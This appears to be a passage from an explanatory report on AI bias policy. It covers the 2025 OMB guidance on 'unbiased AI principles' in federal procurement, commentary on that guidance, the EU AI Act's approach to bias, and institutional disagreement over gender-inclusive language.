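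On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum on how agencies should apply the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). According to CDO Magazine, vendors must give agencies enough information to show that their models follow the principles. Summaries of training and evaluation scores can count, and OMB tells agencies not to demand the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

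Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) describes the guidance as closer to ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than to the order's political language. The guidance also covers image and voice tools but exempts national security systems. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts.

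The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the guidance as in force from March 11, 2026, in its entry *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The guidance expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Both documents apply to government purchases, so a company can still sell a model with different defaults to everyone else.

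European law treats bias mainly as a matter of discrimination. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Writing love stories isn't a high-risk use, so a chatbot's habit of giving every fictional nurse a husband doesn't by itself bring it under this duty. The Act and the US order therefore don't directly contradict each other on fictional characters.

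Institutions disagree about inclusive wording. Wróblewska and Żuk note that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, encourages its members to remove sexism from language. But Sitaram and colleagues report that the official language bodies for Spanish, for German and for French in Quebec discourage some new gender-neutral forms. A model that puts asterisks in German nouns may please readers who want inclusive language while breaking the official spelling rules.
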